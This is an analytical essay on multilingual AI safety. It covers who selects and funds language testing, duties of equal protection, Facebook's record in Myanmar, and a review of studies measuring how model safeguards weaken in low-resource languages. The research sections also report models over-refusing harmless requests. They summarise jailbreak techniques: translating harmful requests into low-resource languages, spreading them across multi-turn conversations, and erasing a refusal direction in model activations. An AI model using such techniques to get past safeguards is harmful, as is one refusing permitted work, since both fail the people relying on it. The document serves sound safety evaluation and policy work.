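The network could let countries outside it nominate languages and suggest local graders, and its richer members could pay. At the New Delhi summit, 15 research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which could help find graders. The graders would need training and pay, but that is much cheaper than setting up a new institute in every country.

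### Who would choose, pay and decide

Under this approach, the institutes choose the languages and run the tests. In practice, each institute proposes languages its staff can speak. In the joint exercises, Singapore's staff ran the main multilingual tests, and each institute graded one to three languages. This gave the results a common format, while people who knew the language judged each answer.

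Taxpayers would pay for the testing. That keeps companies from shortening the list of languages to save money, but it also means Kenyans help pay to find faults in models that American companies profit from. Governments could instead charge the companies a fee, as many drug regulators do, and let the institutes decide which languages to spend it on. Companies could still object to the size of the fee.

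The institutes have no general power to stop a release, and the network has not asked for one. In its February 2025 statement, the network warned readers not to treat the results as a sign of whether a model is unsafe or fit for release. That warning was reasonable for an experiment in methods, but tests meant to protect the public would need clear standards for failure and someone with the authority to act when a model fails.

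The European Commission comes closest to having that authority. It took part in the exercise on agents, and its AI Office can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model in the EU. If another institute found a severe fault in a model's Telugu responses, it could pass the evidence to the Office. The Office would probably still have to show that the fault created a risk in Europe, which would be hard if the fault were bad medical advice that only Telugu speakers receive.

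## Protect every speaker equally, and give speakers a say

If a model gives a woman in Hyderabad dangerous medical advice in Telugu, its good advice in English doesn't make her any safer. Some civil society groups therefore focus first on the people a model could harm, whatever language they speak and however little a company earns from them. Bhatia and colleagues want AI systems to work equally well across languages.

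### The argument for equal protection

The argument has three premises:

1. A company owes protection from foreseeable harm to everyone its product reaches.
2. AI models reach speakers of low-resource languages.
3. A shortage of data does not cancel the duty, because companies profit from reaching more people and can pay to fill the gap.

The conclusion is that companies must protect these speakers as well as they protect English speakers.

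Few people would deny that companies owe some protection to everyone their products reach, and much of product safety law rests on this idea. The law usually requires reasonable care, which takes cost into account. For example, a carmaker must fit working brakes but doesn't have to build a car that can't crash. For a language with a few thousand speakers, reasonable care might mean only a quick check.

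The harm must also be foreseeable. Once Inuwa-Dutse had published answers in Hausa that recommended rat poison as food, OpenAI could foresee bad food advice in that language. In a language nobody has tested, a company can foresee only that the safeguards may be weaker than in English. That is a reason to test the language, but the company won't know which harms to look for.

Models seem to reach people whose languages no provider lists. Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, interviewed five Indian health organisations, four of which had already launched chatbots. One of the four works in Telugu, so its users may rely on a model whose provider never said it worked in Telugu. The organisations said women in particular may find it easier to ask a chatbot a sensitive question than to ask their family. People who never use a chatbot can be harmed too,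 for example by a scam message that a model wrote in their language.

The premise about profit is the weakest. A company may earn nothing from people who use its free version in Hausa, and it pays for the computing power behind every answer. A better reason to hold the company responsible is that it chose to release a model that answers in Hausa and can change that model more easily than anyone else. This reason also applies to open-weight models that companies give away.

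The premises also justify only some protection for everyone. Equal protection needs a further argument, such as that a company shouldn't expose one group of users to more danger than another without a good reason. That principle is about each speaker's own chance of being harmed, whereas adding up harm over all users favours the largest languages.

If safeguards start out weaker in Hausa than in English, a company would have to spend more per speaker on Hausa to raise them to the English level. Weakening the English safeguards would also make protection equal, but it would help nobody. The argument for equal protection therefore works best as a case for a minimum level of safety in every language, with extra effort where speakers are furthest below it.

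### Whom the law binds

Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on grounds that include language, and Article 22 requires the Union to respect linguistic diversity. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law, but generally not private companies. The EU's Court of Justice has let a job applicant rely on Article 21 against a private employer, but that case concerned religious discrimination at work, which a directive already banned. A Latvian speaker who sued a chatbot company over weak safeguards in Latvian would be asking the court to go much further.

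Article 26 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, requires the law to protect everyone equally against discrimination on grounds such as language. Under Article 27, states may not deny members of linguistic minorities the right to use their own language with one another.

The covenant binds states, as Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) explains. A government that replaced a health helpline with a chatbot that was safe only in the majority language might breach Article 26. The company that supplied the chatbot would not be in breach unless the government had passed a law covering companies.

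Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should avoid contributing to harm, look for risks in advance and check whether their responses work, taking extra care in areas of conflict. But the principles are not a treaty, and ignoring them is not in itself illegal.

They also allow companies to set priorities. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) of Facebook in Myanmar ranked harms by factors taken partly from the principles, including how many people a harm could affect, how serious it would be for them, and whether any remedy could restore them to their earlier position. An AI company that followed this method would start with the languages in which people face the worst harm, and wouldn't have to test every language equally before its first release.

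### Facebook in Myanmar

Facebook gained users in Myanmar much faster than it hired people who understood Burmese. A visitor to the company's headquarters in early 2014 heard that one Burmese speaker, in Dublin, was reviewing flagged Burmese posts, according to Gizmodo. The Intercept (2018) put the number of Burmese-speaking reviewers at fewer than five in 2015. By mid-2018, Facebook had around 20 million users in Myanmar and no staff there.

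In 2017, Myanmar's military committed atrocities against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. A fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council reported in August 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people who wanted to spread hate, and that the company's response had been "slow and ineffective". The mission did not determine how much violence the posts had caused, but it called for an independent investigation into this. UN investigators reviewed 10,000 posts from the second half of 2017 and concluded in 2024, according to Human Rights Myanmar, that coordinated online hate campaigns had been part of the environment in which the atrocities took place.

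Facebook paid for BSR's assessment, but BSR kept editorial control. Most of the people BSR interviewed thought Facebook's rules were adequate but poorly enforced. Local organisations had been raising concerns since 2012. Some had reported so many posts that one interviewee felt Facebook had "outsourced the job to us", without the resources to do it.

In *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018), Facebook agreed that it had not done enough. It increased its Myanmar-language reviewers from 60 in August 2018 to 99 by early November. In late 2017, it found 13% of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar before anyone reported it. By the third quarter of 2018, that share had risen to 63%. These percentages don't measure how much hate speech Facebook missed, but the hiring supports the claim that a rich company can fill a language gap once it decides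 to.

Adding reviewers did not solve every problem. Most people in Myanmar typed Burmese in Zawgyi, an encoding that doesn't follow the international standard. According to Warofka, this made harmful posts harder for software to detect and for users to report. Burmese-language reviewers also couldn't be expected to cover the country's other languages, such as Shan, Karen and Mon.

The comparison with AI models is imperfect. Facebook showed its users' posts to many other people, while a chatbot writes its own answers, usually for one person. An AI company therefore has more control over the words, but a single bad answer does less damage unless somebody posts it elsewhere.

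The UN mission also recommended that social media companies study the effects on human rights before entering any new market, especially one with ethnic or religious tensions (reprinted in Sri Lanka Brief's *OHCHR Myanmar report*). This is harder for AI companies, because a new model can reach speakers of hundreds of languages on the day of its release.

### What civil society groups asked for in 2026

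In April 2026, Bhatia and colleagues reported the conclusions of a meeting that several research and advocacy groups held at the New Delhi summit. They want tests that reflect local culture and the setting in which people will use a model. Tuberculosis is common in India and much rarer in most Western countries, so a translated Western health test might leave out the symptoms that worry many Indian users.

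They want local experts, speakers of the language and likely users to help write and run the tests. They also want independent evaluators and legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. In their view, companies should publish detailed results and tell the communities they consulted what they have changed. They object that companies now tend to consult outside experts only occasionally and as an afterthought.

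These demands are more about the quality of tests than the number of languages. The article includes no minimum number and no call for companies to delay a release until the tests are finished.

### Singapore's search for stereotypes

Speakers of Asian languages did much of the testing in a red-teaming challenge that IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, ran in late 2024 with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. Fifty-four experts from nine countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, took part in person, and more than 300 other people joined online. They tested four models for cultural stereotypes in English and eight Asian languages.

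Before the challenge, experts from each country chose the three kinds of bias that most concerned them. India's list included caste, and South Korea's included physical appearance. Neither was among the nine categories used to compare the countries, so a developer using only those nine could have missed both. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) similarly criticise companies' own red teams for favouring the developer's categories of harm over those that users might choose, and for often lacking diversity.

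The experts were told to write as ordinary users, not attackers. In half a day, they collected 1,335 biased answers, 86.1% of them with a single prompt. That share is high partly because the scoring system rewarded single prompts, since they are easier to turn into a benchmark. Questions about flattering traits worked well, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people.

Prompts in Asian languages produced 69.4% of the biased answers, and English prompts produced 30.6%. These figures are shares of all the biased answers, not failure rates for each language. If participants had sent about 70% of their prompts in Asian languages, the split would have been much the same even if safeguards worked equally well in all the languages. IMDA accepts that the participants' language skills also affected the figures.

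The eight Asian languages were Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Thai and Vietnamese. The challenge gave speakers of these languages a say in what to test for, but all eight are large national languages, so it did little for smaller ones. India was considering a similar exercise that would go beyond Hindi. The next challenge had more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), but it tested whether AI apps leak data.

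### Health questions from Indian speakers

Samiksha is a method for building tests with the people who might use a chatbot. Karya, an Indian organisation that offers paid data work, developed it with Microsoft Research India and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. They first tried it on health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam in the summer of 2025.

The researchers asked the five health organisations what people ask about and what a good answer looks like. They turned the replies into eight topics, such as maternal health and caring for older relatives, plus a category for everything else. Fifteen native speakers then wrote 810 questions, 270 in each language. The questions included whether papaya leaves cure dengue fever and how to control diabetes without tablets.

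Twenty-three speakers, including 12 of the original writers, also helped to mark the answers. They rated answers from three models for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, compared them in pairs, and recorded spoken explanations of their choices.

Hamna and colleagues then had two language models grade the same answers. The model judges gave almost everything top marks, and their scores had a correlation of only about 0.13 with the human ones, which means that one set of scores explains less than 2% of the variation in the other. A low correlation is hard to avoid when nearly every answer gets the same mark, but a tester still can't use these judges to separate good answers from mediocre ones. Like the humans, the model judges rated Llama 3.1 the worst of the three.

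Bhatia and colleagues credit India's community health workers, known as ASHA workers, with helping to create Samiksha, but the workers have a smaller role in the published account of the first study. Paid data workers wrote and marked the questions. The health organisations reported that ASHA workers prefer short answers, while patients and carers like longer, more reassuring ones.

Those data workers, who weren't doctors, found accuracy hard to judge. A user may prefer a clear, kind answer that is medically wrong. Hamna and colleagues recommend separate expert marking for accuracy and safety. The first study is therefore a better guide to whether answers suit Indian users than to whether they are dangerous. It also didn't test jailbreaks.

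The project grew quickly. A month before the New Delhi summit, the Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* reported more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages and over 100,000 human evaluations. The questions now also covered education and farming, and experts checked a sample of the community's marking. A group in Sri Lanka had run its own small version. The method can therefore work at a much larger scale, at least in a country with organisations like Karya.

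### Would companies withdraw languages?

The most serious objection to a strict duty is that it could leave some people unable to use a model in their own language. If a company had to make its model as safe in Hausa as in English before release, it might find it cheaper to block Hausa.

Companies have a reason to make this threat whether or not they would carry it out. When Facebook came under pressure over Myanmar, it hired reviewers instead of leaving. But it had 20 million users there, and a company might well drop a language with 50,000 speakers who pay nothing. So the value of a strict duty depends partly on what a company is allowed to do with a language it hasn't tested.

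The company could withhold the language. It would lose little by doing so, and the loss would fall mainly on people who speak no other language, since anyone fluent in English could keep using the model. Myanmar shows how much people can value even a dangerous service. BSR's interviewees credited Facebook with a large increase in freedom of expression. One who complained that activists were being harassed on the platform still said, "we desperately want Facebook to succeed in Myanmar." Users of an AI model might feel the same way, although it is a different kind of service.

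The company could instead translate conversations into a language it has tested. Software would translate a Hausa question into English, the model would answer in English, and the software would translate the answer back. The safeguards would then work in the language where they are probably strongest. Several companies could also share one well-tested Hausa translator, which would cost less than testing every new model in Hausa.

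But users would suffer from the translation errors. In the Samiksha project, even native speakers struggled to translate questions such as "how to take the shadow pill" without medical knowledge. Even when the translation is correct, the reply can fail to give users what they need. The Collective Intelligence Project describes a woman who told a chatbot, in a mixture of Hindi and English, that her husband sometimes hit her, and that she wanted to be safe but didn't want him to go to jail. The chatbot replied in English with the relevant section of the law. A reply based on the experience of a helpline counsellor in New Delhi offered her a confidential number to call, and one based on advice from legal organisations explained that a protection order is different from sending him to jail.

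A label marking the language as untested, like the disclaimers that Yong and colleagues suggest, would leave the risk with users and anyone they harm. Labels work best for people who can judge an answer themselves or get help elsewhere. BSR found that most people in Myanmar lacked the skills to judge what they read online, so a label might not have helped them much.

Finally, the company could release the model and monitor it. The best evidence on this again comes from Myanmar. Between August 2025 and July 2026, Human Rights Myanmar found 232 Facebook posts that it judged serious enough that international law would allow or require restricting them. Within a month, 132 had disappeared, though the people who posted them may have deleted some. The group reported the other 100 through ordinary accounts, and Facebook removed three, then 13 more after appeals. The remaining 84 posts, or 36% of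 the original 232, stayed up.

The sample isn't representative, and it leaves out the most dangerous posts, which the group reported immediately. But the results are poor for a company that had years of warning about this country. Monitoring a chatbot could be even harder, because outside groups can search public posts but not private conversations, and a user who believes an insecticide is food has no reason to complain.

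| What the company does | Who bears the cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds the language | Speakers, especially those with no other language | Indirect: people in Myanmar valued Facebook despite its harms |
| Translates through a tested language | The company pays for translation, and speakers bear the errors | Indirect: native speakers found some health questions hard to translate |
| Labels the language untested | Speakers and anyone harmed by other users | Indirect: many people in Myanmar could not easily judge online information |
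| Releases and monitors | Speakers harmed before the company acts, and groups that report problems unpaid | Direct for a social network: 36% of the posts stayed up |

For everyday questions, a label and monitoring by paid native speakers seem better than withholding the language, because most mistakes would be minor and speakers would lose a lot without it. These measures are not enough for questions about medicine or suicide, where one bad answer could kill someone. For those questions, the company could translate through a tested language and direct people to a local service. For weapons and other severe misuse, it could translate each message into English only for the safety filter and let the model reply in the user's language.

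Companies would have less reason to withdraw under a duty that allowed these choices than under one that required full equality on the day of release. The duty could set a deadline for each language based on how serious the likely harm is. A company that withheld a language would have to explain why in public.

### Who would choose, pay, test and stop a release

Speakers have had less say over which languages are tested than over what the tests contain. In Singapore's challenge, each partner institute tested English and one other language. In Samiksha, the health organisations shaped the topics, but the research partners ran the project. Speakers' organisations could nominate languages, and a provider that rejected a nomination would have to publish its reasons.

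Deciding who should speak for a whole language is hard. The 15 people who wrote the Samiksha questions were all between 19 and 36 and used chatbots regularly, and all but one had studied beyond high school. Native speakers can also share the prejudices a test is meant to catch. BSR found discriminatory beliefs among teachers, politicians and religious leaders in Myanmar, so a panel drawn only from the Burmese-speaking majority might approve an insulting answer about the Rohingya. A panel would need members of the groups most likely to be targeted.

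The argument for equal protection requires providers to pay. In the first Samiksha study, data workers earned 10 rupees (about 12 US cents) for each question they wrote or translated and 20 rupees for each evaluation. The health organisations were not paid for their time, although the researchers plan to pay such groups as the project grows. Providers could fund this work through an independent body, so that they would not choose which organisations to hire.

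Speakers would run the tests with doctors, lawyers or other subject experts. To do this before release, they would need access to an unreleased model. Samiksha's first study and Singapore's challenge both used models that were already available. A small panel of paid speakers under confidentiality agreements could test the model before release, and a larger public exercise could follow.

Neither exercise gave speakers the power to stop a release. If every language community had a veto, any one of thousands could keep a model from everyone else. A more practical power would cover only the community's own language. When speakers documented a serious harm, the provider would have a fixed time to repair the safeguards, translate the affected questions into a tested language before answering, or stop answering them. The provider would need to face a penalty for missing the deadline. Human Rights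 Myanmar sent Facebook 100 reports, and after a month eight still had no decision.

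## Whether safety shown in English holds in other languages

In 2023, researchers found that translating harmful requests into low-resource languages could get them past a leading model's safeguards. How far the problem extends, and whether developers have since fixed it, is still in dispute. If a model that refused a dangerous request in English also refused it in Telugu, Hausa and Latvian, English tests would nearly be enough, and it would matter much less who chose the list of languages.

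### How English training could protect other languages

A model turns the words of a prompt into long lists of numbers called activations. Sentences with the same meaning often produce similar activations in different languages, which helps a model apply what it learned in English to Swahili. Likewise, if a model has one internal signal for harmful requests in all languages, training it to refuse them in English would also teach it to refuse them in other languages.

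Researchers find such a signal by averaging a model's activations for a set of harmful prompts and subtracting the average for a set of harmless ones. This gives a direction, and the further a prompt's activations lie along it, the more strongly the model represents the prompt as harmful. Erasing the direction while the model runs can stop it refusing. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) took a direction from English prompts and erased it while models answered harmful prompts in other languages, then did the same with directions from three other languages. As the title states, the refusal direction was universal across "safety-aligned" languages, meaning those in which the model already refuses reliably. The dispute is mostly about languages in which the model may not refuse reliably.

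*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three small open-weight models in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages. They refused 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages.

The models still seemed to detect the harm. Aziz and colleagues derived a harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in all 23. In most languages, a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one more than 85% of the time. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages had lower scores overall, so fewer of them reached the level at which the model refuses. When the researchers strengthened the harmfulness signal, many of the refusals came back.

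This suggests a repair that needs few examples. Aziz and colleagues built a small classifier, tuned it on 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language, and used it to strengthen or erase the signal for each prompt. The gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose from about 34 percentage points to 54.5. A developer could collect that many examples in Hausa in a day or two, but the method requires access to the model's internals.

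### Why the protection may not arrive

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached a gloomier conclusion about Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Let *e* be the English direction and *d* the direction from harmless to harmful prompts in another language. They measured how much of the English signal survives:

share retained = (*d* · *e*) / (*e* · *e*) × 100%

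For Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5, the share was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%. In six combinations, the share was negative for translated prompts, meaning the model registered harmful prompts as slightly less harmful than harmless ones.

This conflicts with Aziz and colleagues' findings, since both groups tested Swahili and Amharic in small Llama and Qwen2.5 models. The results may differ partly because Oppong and colleagues' main results come from the same layer of every model, while Aziz and colleagues picked the layer in each model where erasing the signal reduced refusals most. The choice of harmless prompts also matters. According to *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026), models' internal representation of harm does get worse in lower-resource languages when the harmless prompts closely resemble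 harmful ones. For example, a model might be able to tell a request for bomb-making instructions from a request for a cake recipe in Yoruba, but not from a question about bomb disposal.

Both groups agree that the refusal signal is weaker in low-resource languages. The obvious cause is that developers train models to refuse mostly in English and a few other high-resource languages. This training seems to carry over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish, as *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports. That should help Czech more than Hausa, which has no close relative among the high-resource languages.

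Safety may not carry over even to a language closely related to a widely used one. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-14B, an older open-weight model, complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Tajik is closely related to Persian, which has far more text online, but it is mostly written in Cyrillic, which may make the similarity harder for the model to detect.

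### What the broadest tests found

The largest recent study of closed models did not find that English was consistently the safest language. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, gave 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They ran each prompt ten times on 61 configurations (16 models, most of them at several randomness settings), producing about 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 graded the answers. On a sample of 300, its safe-or-unsafe verdicts matched those of two human graders at least 93% of the time.

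A plain failure rate doesn't show why a model failed, so Zhang and colleagues borrowed a method that exam designers use to separate the ability of students from the difficulty of questions:

probability of a safe answer = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The term θ is the model's general safety, and δ is how much better or worse the model does in a particular language. The term β is how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English, γ is how much harder the language makes every prompt, and τ is any extra difficulty of this prompt in this language. The term α is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

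In 22 of the 61 configurations, the model failed most often in English. These included all 16 Grok configurations and all four from DeepSeek. Because several configurations share a model, the 22 probably represent only six or seven models. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts but only 12.3% of the Bengali ones, and a check showed that it had rarely misunderstood the question. OpenAI's models often followed the expected pattern and did worst in Swahili or Javanese. In a second set of prompts, Zhang and colleagues again found models that did worst in English, but they could not explain why.

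They also asked whether bad translations had created the gaps. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but the errors that mattered were large. In Bengali, a question about hot-wiring a car was mistranslated as one about warming it up, and that prompt had the second-highest τ in the study.

*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well nine models recognised harmful content and how safely they answered, using about 45,000 translated, adapted and native items in 12 languages. Only four of the nine models did best in English. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's vulnerability score, where lower is safer, was 14.0 in English, 5.9 in Thai and 28.3 in Hungarian, although Thai and Hungarian have similar amounts of text online. Its good result in Thai came partly from excessive caution, because it also rejected many harmless requests in Thai.

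Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested the widest range of languages in *How I Aligned Your Model*. They used software to turn 200 harmful English requests into versions for 60 languages. Some versions were translations, and others also replaced a detail with a local group, event or institution. They tested eight open-weight models, six of which are in the table, and used another model to grade the answers.

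| Model | Harmful requests answered, English | Translated | With local details | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 31.8% |

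Olmo and GPT-OSS-20B would have tied for first place with perfect scores in an English-only test, but in translation Olmo was the worst of the six models, while GPT-OSS-20B was still nearly perfect. The last column probably exaggerates how often models refuse harmless requests, because human experts agreed only 65% of the time that a "harmless" prompt really was harmless.

GPT-OSS-20B also recommended rat poison as food in Hausa, so its near-perfect score doesn't make it safe for people who ask innocent questions.

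Older research is more consistent. The EACL conference paper *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies published between 2021 and mid-2025. It found that models were typically safer in English, and that small models tuned for one language were often safer in it than larger multilingual models. The joint exercise by government testing bodies, on models from 2024, also found somewhat weaker safeguards outside English. But only 7.7% of the datasets in the review included any of the languages with almost no digital text, so there is least evidence about the languages where the safety gap is probably widest.

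### Whether newer models have closed the gap

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several generations of models in seven African languages, including Hausa, Yoruba and Amharic. It sorts answers into harmful ones, refusals and "deflections", which are neither and usually mean that the model misunderstood the prompt. The last two columns of the table give the harmful share of answers, excluding deflections.

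| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, African languages | Deflected, African languages | Harmful share without deflections, English | Same, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 39.9% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 41% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 16.5% | 23.5% | 15.8% | 17% | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% | 9.3% | 7.6% | 6% | 10% |
| Grok 4.3 | 17.9% | 11.6% | 10.3% | 19% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% | 32.6% | 24% | 15% | 43% |

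On raw rates, GPT-3.5 looks equally safe in English and the African languages only because it misunderstood so much. Without the deflections, the gap for OpenAI's models shrank from 27 percentage points to 11 and then to 4. OpenAI seems to have made its models safer in both English and the African languages, but each generation was still about 1.6 times as likely to give a harmful answer in an African language as in English.

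Progress also differs between companies. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was more than twice as likely to answer harmfully in the African languages as in English. Grok 4.3 did worse in English, as Grok models had in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

The strongest models may have almost no safety gap between languages on simple requests. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores both in English alone and across English and three other languages combined. The other 12 models' combined scores were an average of 0.03 lower than their English scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, 0.12. Because English makes up a quarter of the combined score, its average drop in the other three languages was about 0.16. A model's perfect scores don't establish that its safeguards are equally strong in every language, because the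 prompts were too easy to reveal any difference.

Attacks that spread a harmful request over a whole conversation still work. For *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), Marx and Dunaiski tested seven commercial models, most of them from 2024, in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Single translated requests mostly failed, and only DeepSeek's model gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time. When they spread a request over a conversation, the rates ranged from 52.7% to 83.6% in English, were similar in Afrikaans, and were lower in isiXhosa and isiZulu. For these models, switching from a single request to a conversation affected the rate of harmful answers far more than switching from English to another language.

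The gap therefore seems to be shrinking for plain harmful requests to leading models. Small and open-weight models vary much more. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since these tests.

### The model or its filter

With open-weight models, researchers such as Aziz, Neuwinger and their colleagues tested the models' own answers, so most of the fault lies in the model itself. The cause is harder to find in a closed model, where a filter may act before the user sees anything. Zhang and colleagues found that Grok's interface blocked fewer than 1% of the prompts outright in English, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, so visible blocking can't explain why Grok did worse in English.

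DeepSeek tested its models in 50 languages with and without its external "risk control system". Without that system, DeepSeek-R1 got 74.2% of the possible safety points, compared with 75.2% for GPT-4o, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek called the multilingual safety of its whole system state of the art, so the risk control system presumably raised the score considerably.

Filters, like models, can be less reliable in languages other than English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that one recent filter is said to cover 17 languages and another 119, but that much of their training data is machine-translated English. In independent tests, existing filters did badly on toxic text in several languages, and in a test on hate speech in Southeast Asia, accuracy was lowest in Tagalog. Gaikwad cites research in which English-centred filters became much less accurate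 once prompts were fully adapted to African languages.

If the model and the filter both learned mainly from English, they may miss the same requests. Suppose each misses 10% of harmful requests in Hausa. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% get past both, but if they make the same mistakes, 10% do. To find out how much a filter helps in Hausa, testers therefore have to test the two together as well as separately.

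### Answers too garbled to use

Some people doubt that weak safeguards in a language like Yoruba matter much, because the model may write it too badly to help an attacker. This has been true of some models. In *MSTS* (2025), a test with pictures and text, the open model MiniCPM-2.6 gave unsafe answers 3.0% of the time in English and 7.5% in ten other languages. But only 5.0% of its English answers were safe by accident, compared with 47.8% in the other languages.

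Newer models offer much less of this accidental protection. GPT-3.5 deflected 44% of Akinode and colleagues' prompts in African languages, while GPT-5.2 deflected under 8%. Whether a model becomes less safe as it deflects less depends on whether it learns to refuse in a language as quickly as it learns to understand that language. OpenAI's models mostly did, since their rate of harmful answers also fell.

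Deflection is also an imperfect measure of how well a model understands. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 44% of the prompts in African languages but also 22% of those in English, which it understands. It may sometimes change the subject instead of refusing.

Marx and Dunaiski argue that translation quality largely decides whether an attack in a low-resource language works. When native speakers corrected the machine translations and carried on the conversations themselves, the average success rate across all the languages rose from 59.8% to 75.8%. But the rate rose by 15 points in English, which needed no translation, and by only 12 or 13 in isiXhosa and isiZulu, so much of the gain must have come from people adapting to the model's replies. The models also gave more irrelevant and nonsensical answers in isiXhosa and isiZulu, the two languages with the worst translations, which is better evidence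 for the argument.

Free translation software further weakens the argument that poor answers in other languages do little harm. An attacker can translate the answer back into English, so clumsy grammar is no obstacle. A wrong quantity or a missing step would still be an obstacle, but few of these tests checked whether harmful answers were accurate enough to use. For weapons and cyberattacks, accuracy is the more important measurement. The argument fails for ordinary users because a garbled answer about medicine can itself harm them.

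### Harms that a translation leaves out

A translated test leaves out local harms, such as fraud involving *jeonse* rental deposits in South Korea, but the studies differ on how much local content changes the results.

Akinode and colleagues found that models refused culturally adapted prompts least often. Native speakers moved English prompts to African settings, so that a request about cheating in exams became one about Uganda's national school exams. People in Nigeria also wrote new prompts, but the researchers discarded those that GPT-5.2 easily refused. This made that part of the test harder for reasons that may be unrelated to culture.

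In Neuwinger and colleagues' tests, by contrast, all six models in the table answered fewer of the prompts with local details than of the plain translations. Some failures still appeared only with the local versions. The two sets aren't fully comparable, because software picked the prompts in which a local detail would fit, and the local set was much smaller.

Oppong and colleagues found that translated and localised prompts had almost the same effect inside the models. The directions of the two effects had a similarity between 0.95 and 0.996, where 1 means identical. This suggests that the language itself weakened the refusal signal more than the local content did. But the researchers measured both effects against the same set of harmless prompts, which raises the similarity.

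These results are consistent if replacing a name has little effect and changing the situation has more. Both Neuwinger's software and Oppong's native speakers started from English lists of harmful requests. For *IndicSafe* (2026), Pattnayak and Chowdhuri started instead with local subjects, such as caste and religion, and tested ten models on 6,000 prompts in 12 Indian and other South Asian languages. The models' safety verdicts agreed across languages for only 12.8% of prompts. That figure may make the models seem less consistent than they are. If agreement requires the same verdict in all 12 languages, a model that independently gave its usual verdict 84% of the time in each language would meet that standard on only about 12% of prompts.

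Local context can also distort a translated test. Native speakers examined 30 perfectly translated prompts from Zhang and colleagues that had unusually high or low difficulty for their language, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. For example, a Bengali request for an American politician's social security number may not look dangerous, because the number has no direct equivalent in some countries. A difference in results on that prompt is weak evidence of how the model treats Bengali speakers' own private data.

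### Predicting a language nobody tested

A short list of test languages would be enough if scores on it reliably predicted scores in every other language. Zhang and colleagues came closest to measuring this. They hid all the results for one language, fitted their formula to the other nine, and predicted which answers in the hidden language would be safe. Given one safe and one unsafe answer, the formula rated the safe one more likely to be safe 87.5% of the time on average, with a range of 76.5% to 91.0% across languages. Predictions based only on each model's overall safety reached 70.1%.

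The formula made this prediction without any information about the hidden language. Including τ, the extra difficulty of a prompt in one language, made no difference because nobody can estimate τ for a language without data. The prediction worked because some models are safer than others in most languages, and some prompts are harder than others in most languages.

But this measures only whether the predictions put answers in the right order, and a regulator needs more than that. Suppose a model fails on 2% of prompts in nine languages and 20% in the tenth. If it fails on the prompts the formula ranked riskiest, the formula can score very well while missing the tenfold rise in failures. The study also covered only ten languages, none as extreme as Tajik or Bashkir in the older Qwen model.

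In another rough check, using scores published by Ning and colleagues, nine models ranked in almost the same order in English and Thai, with a rank correlation of 0.85 (1 would be the same order). The correlation with English was 0.77 for Malay and 0.72 for Bengali, but only 0.45 for Hungarian, which has more text online than either. A model may also keep its rank in another language and still be less safe than it is in English. GPT-4o was the second-safest of the nine in both English and Thai, but its vulnerability score rose from 15.6 in English to 18.6 in Thai, and to 30.5 in Hungarian.

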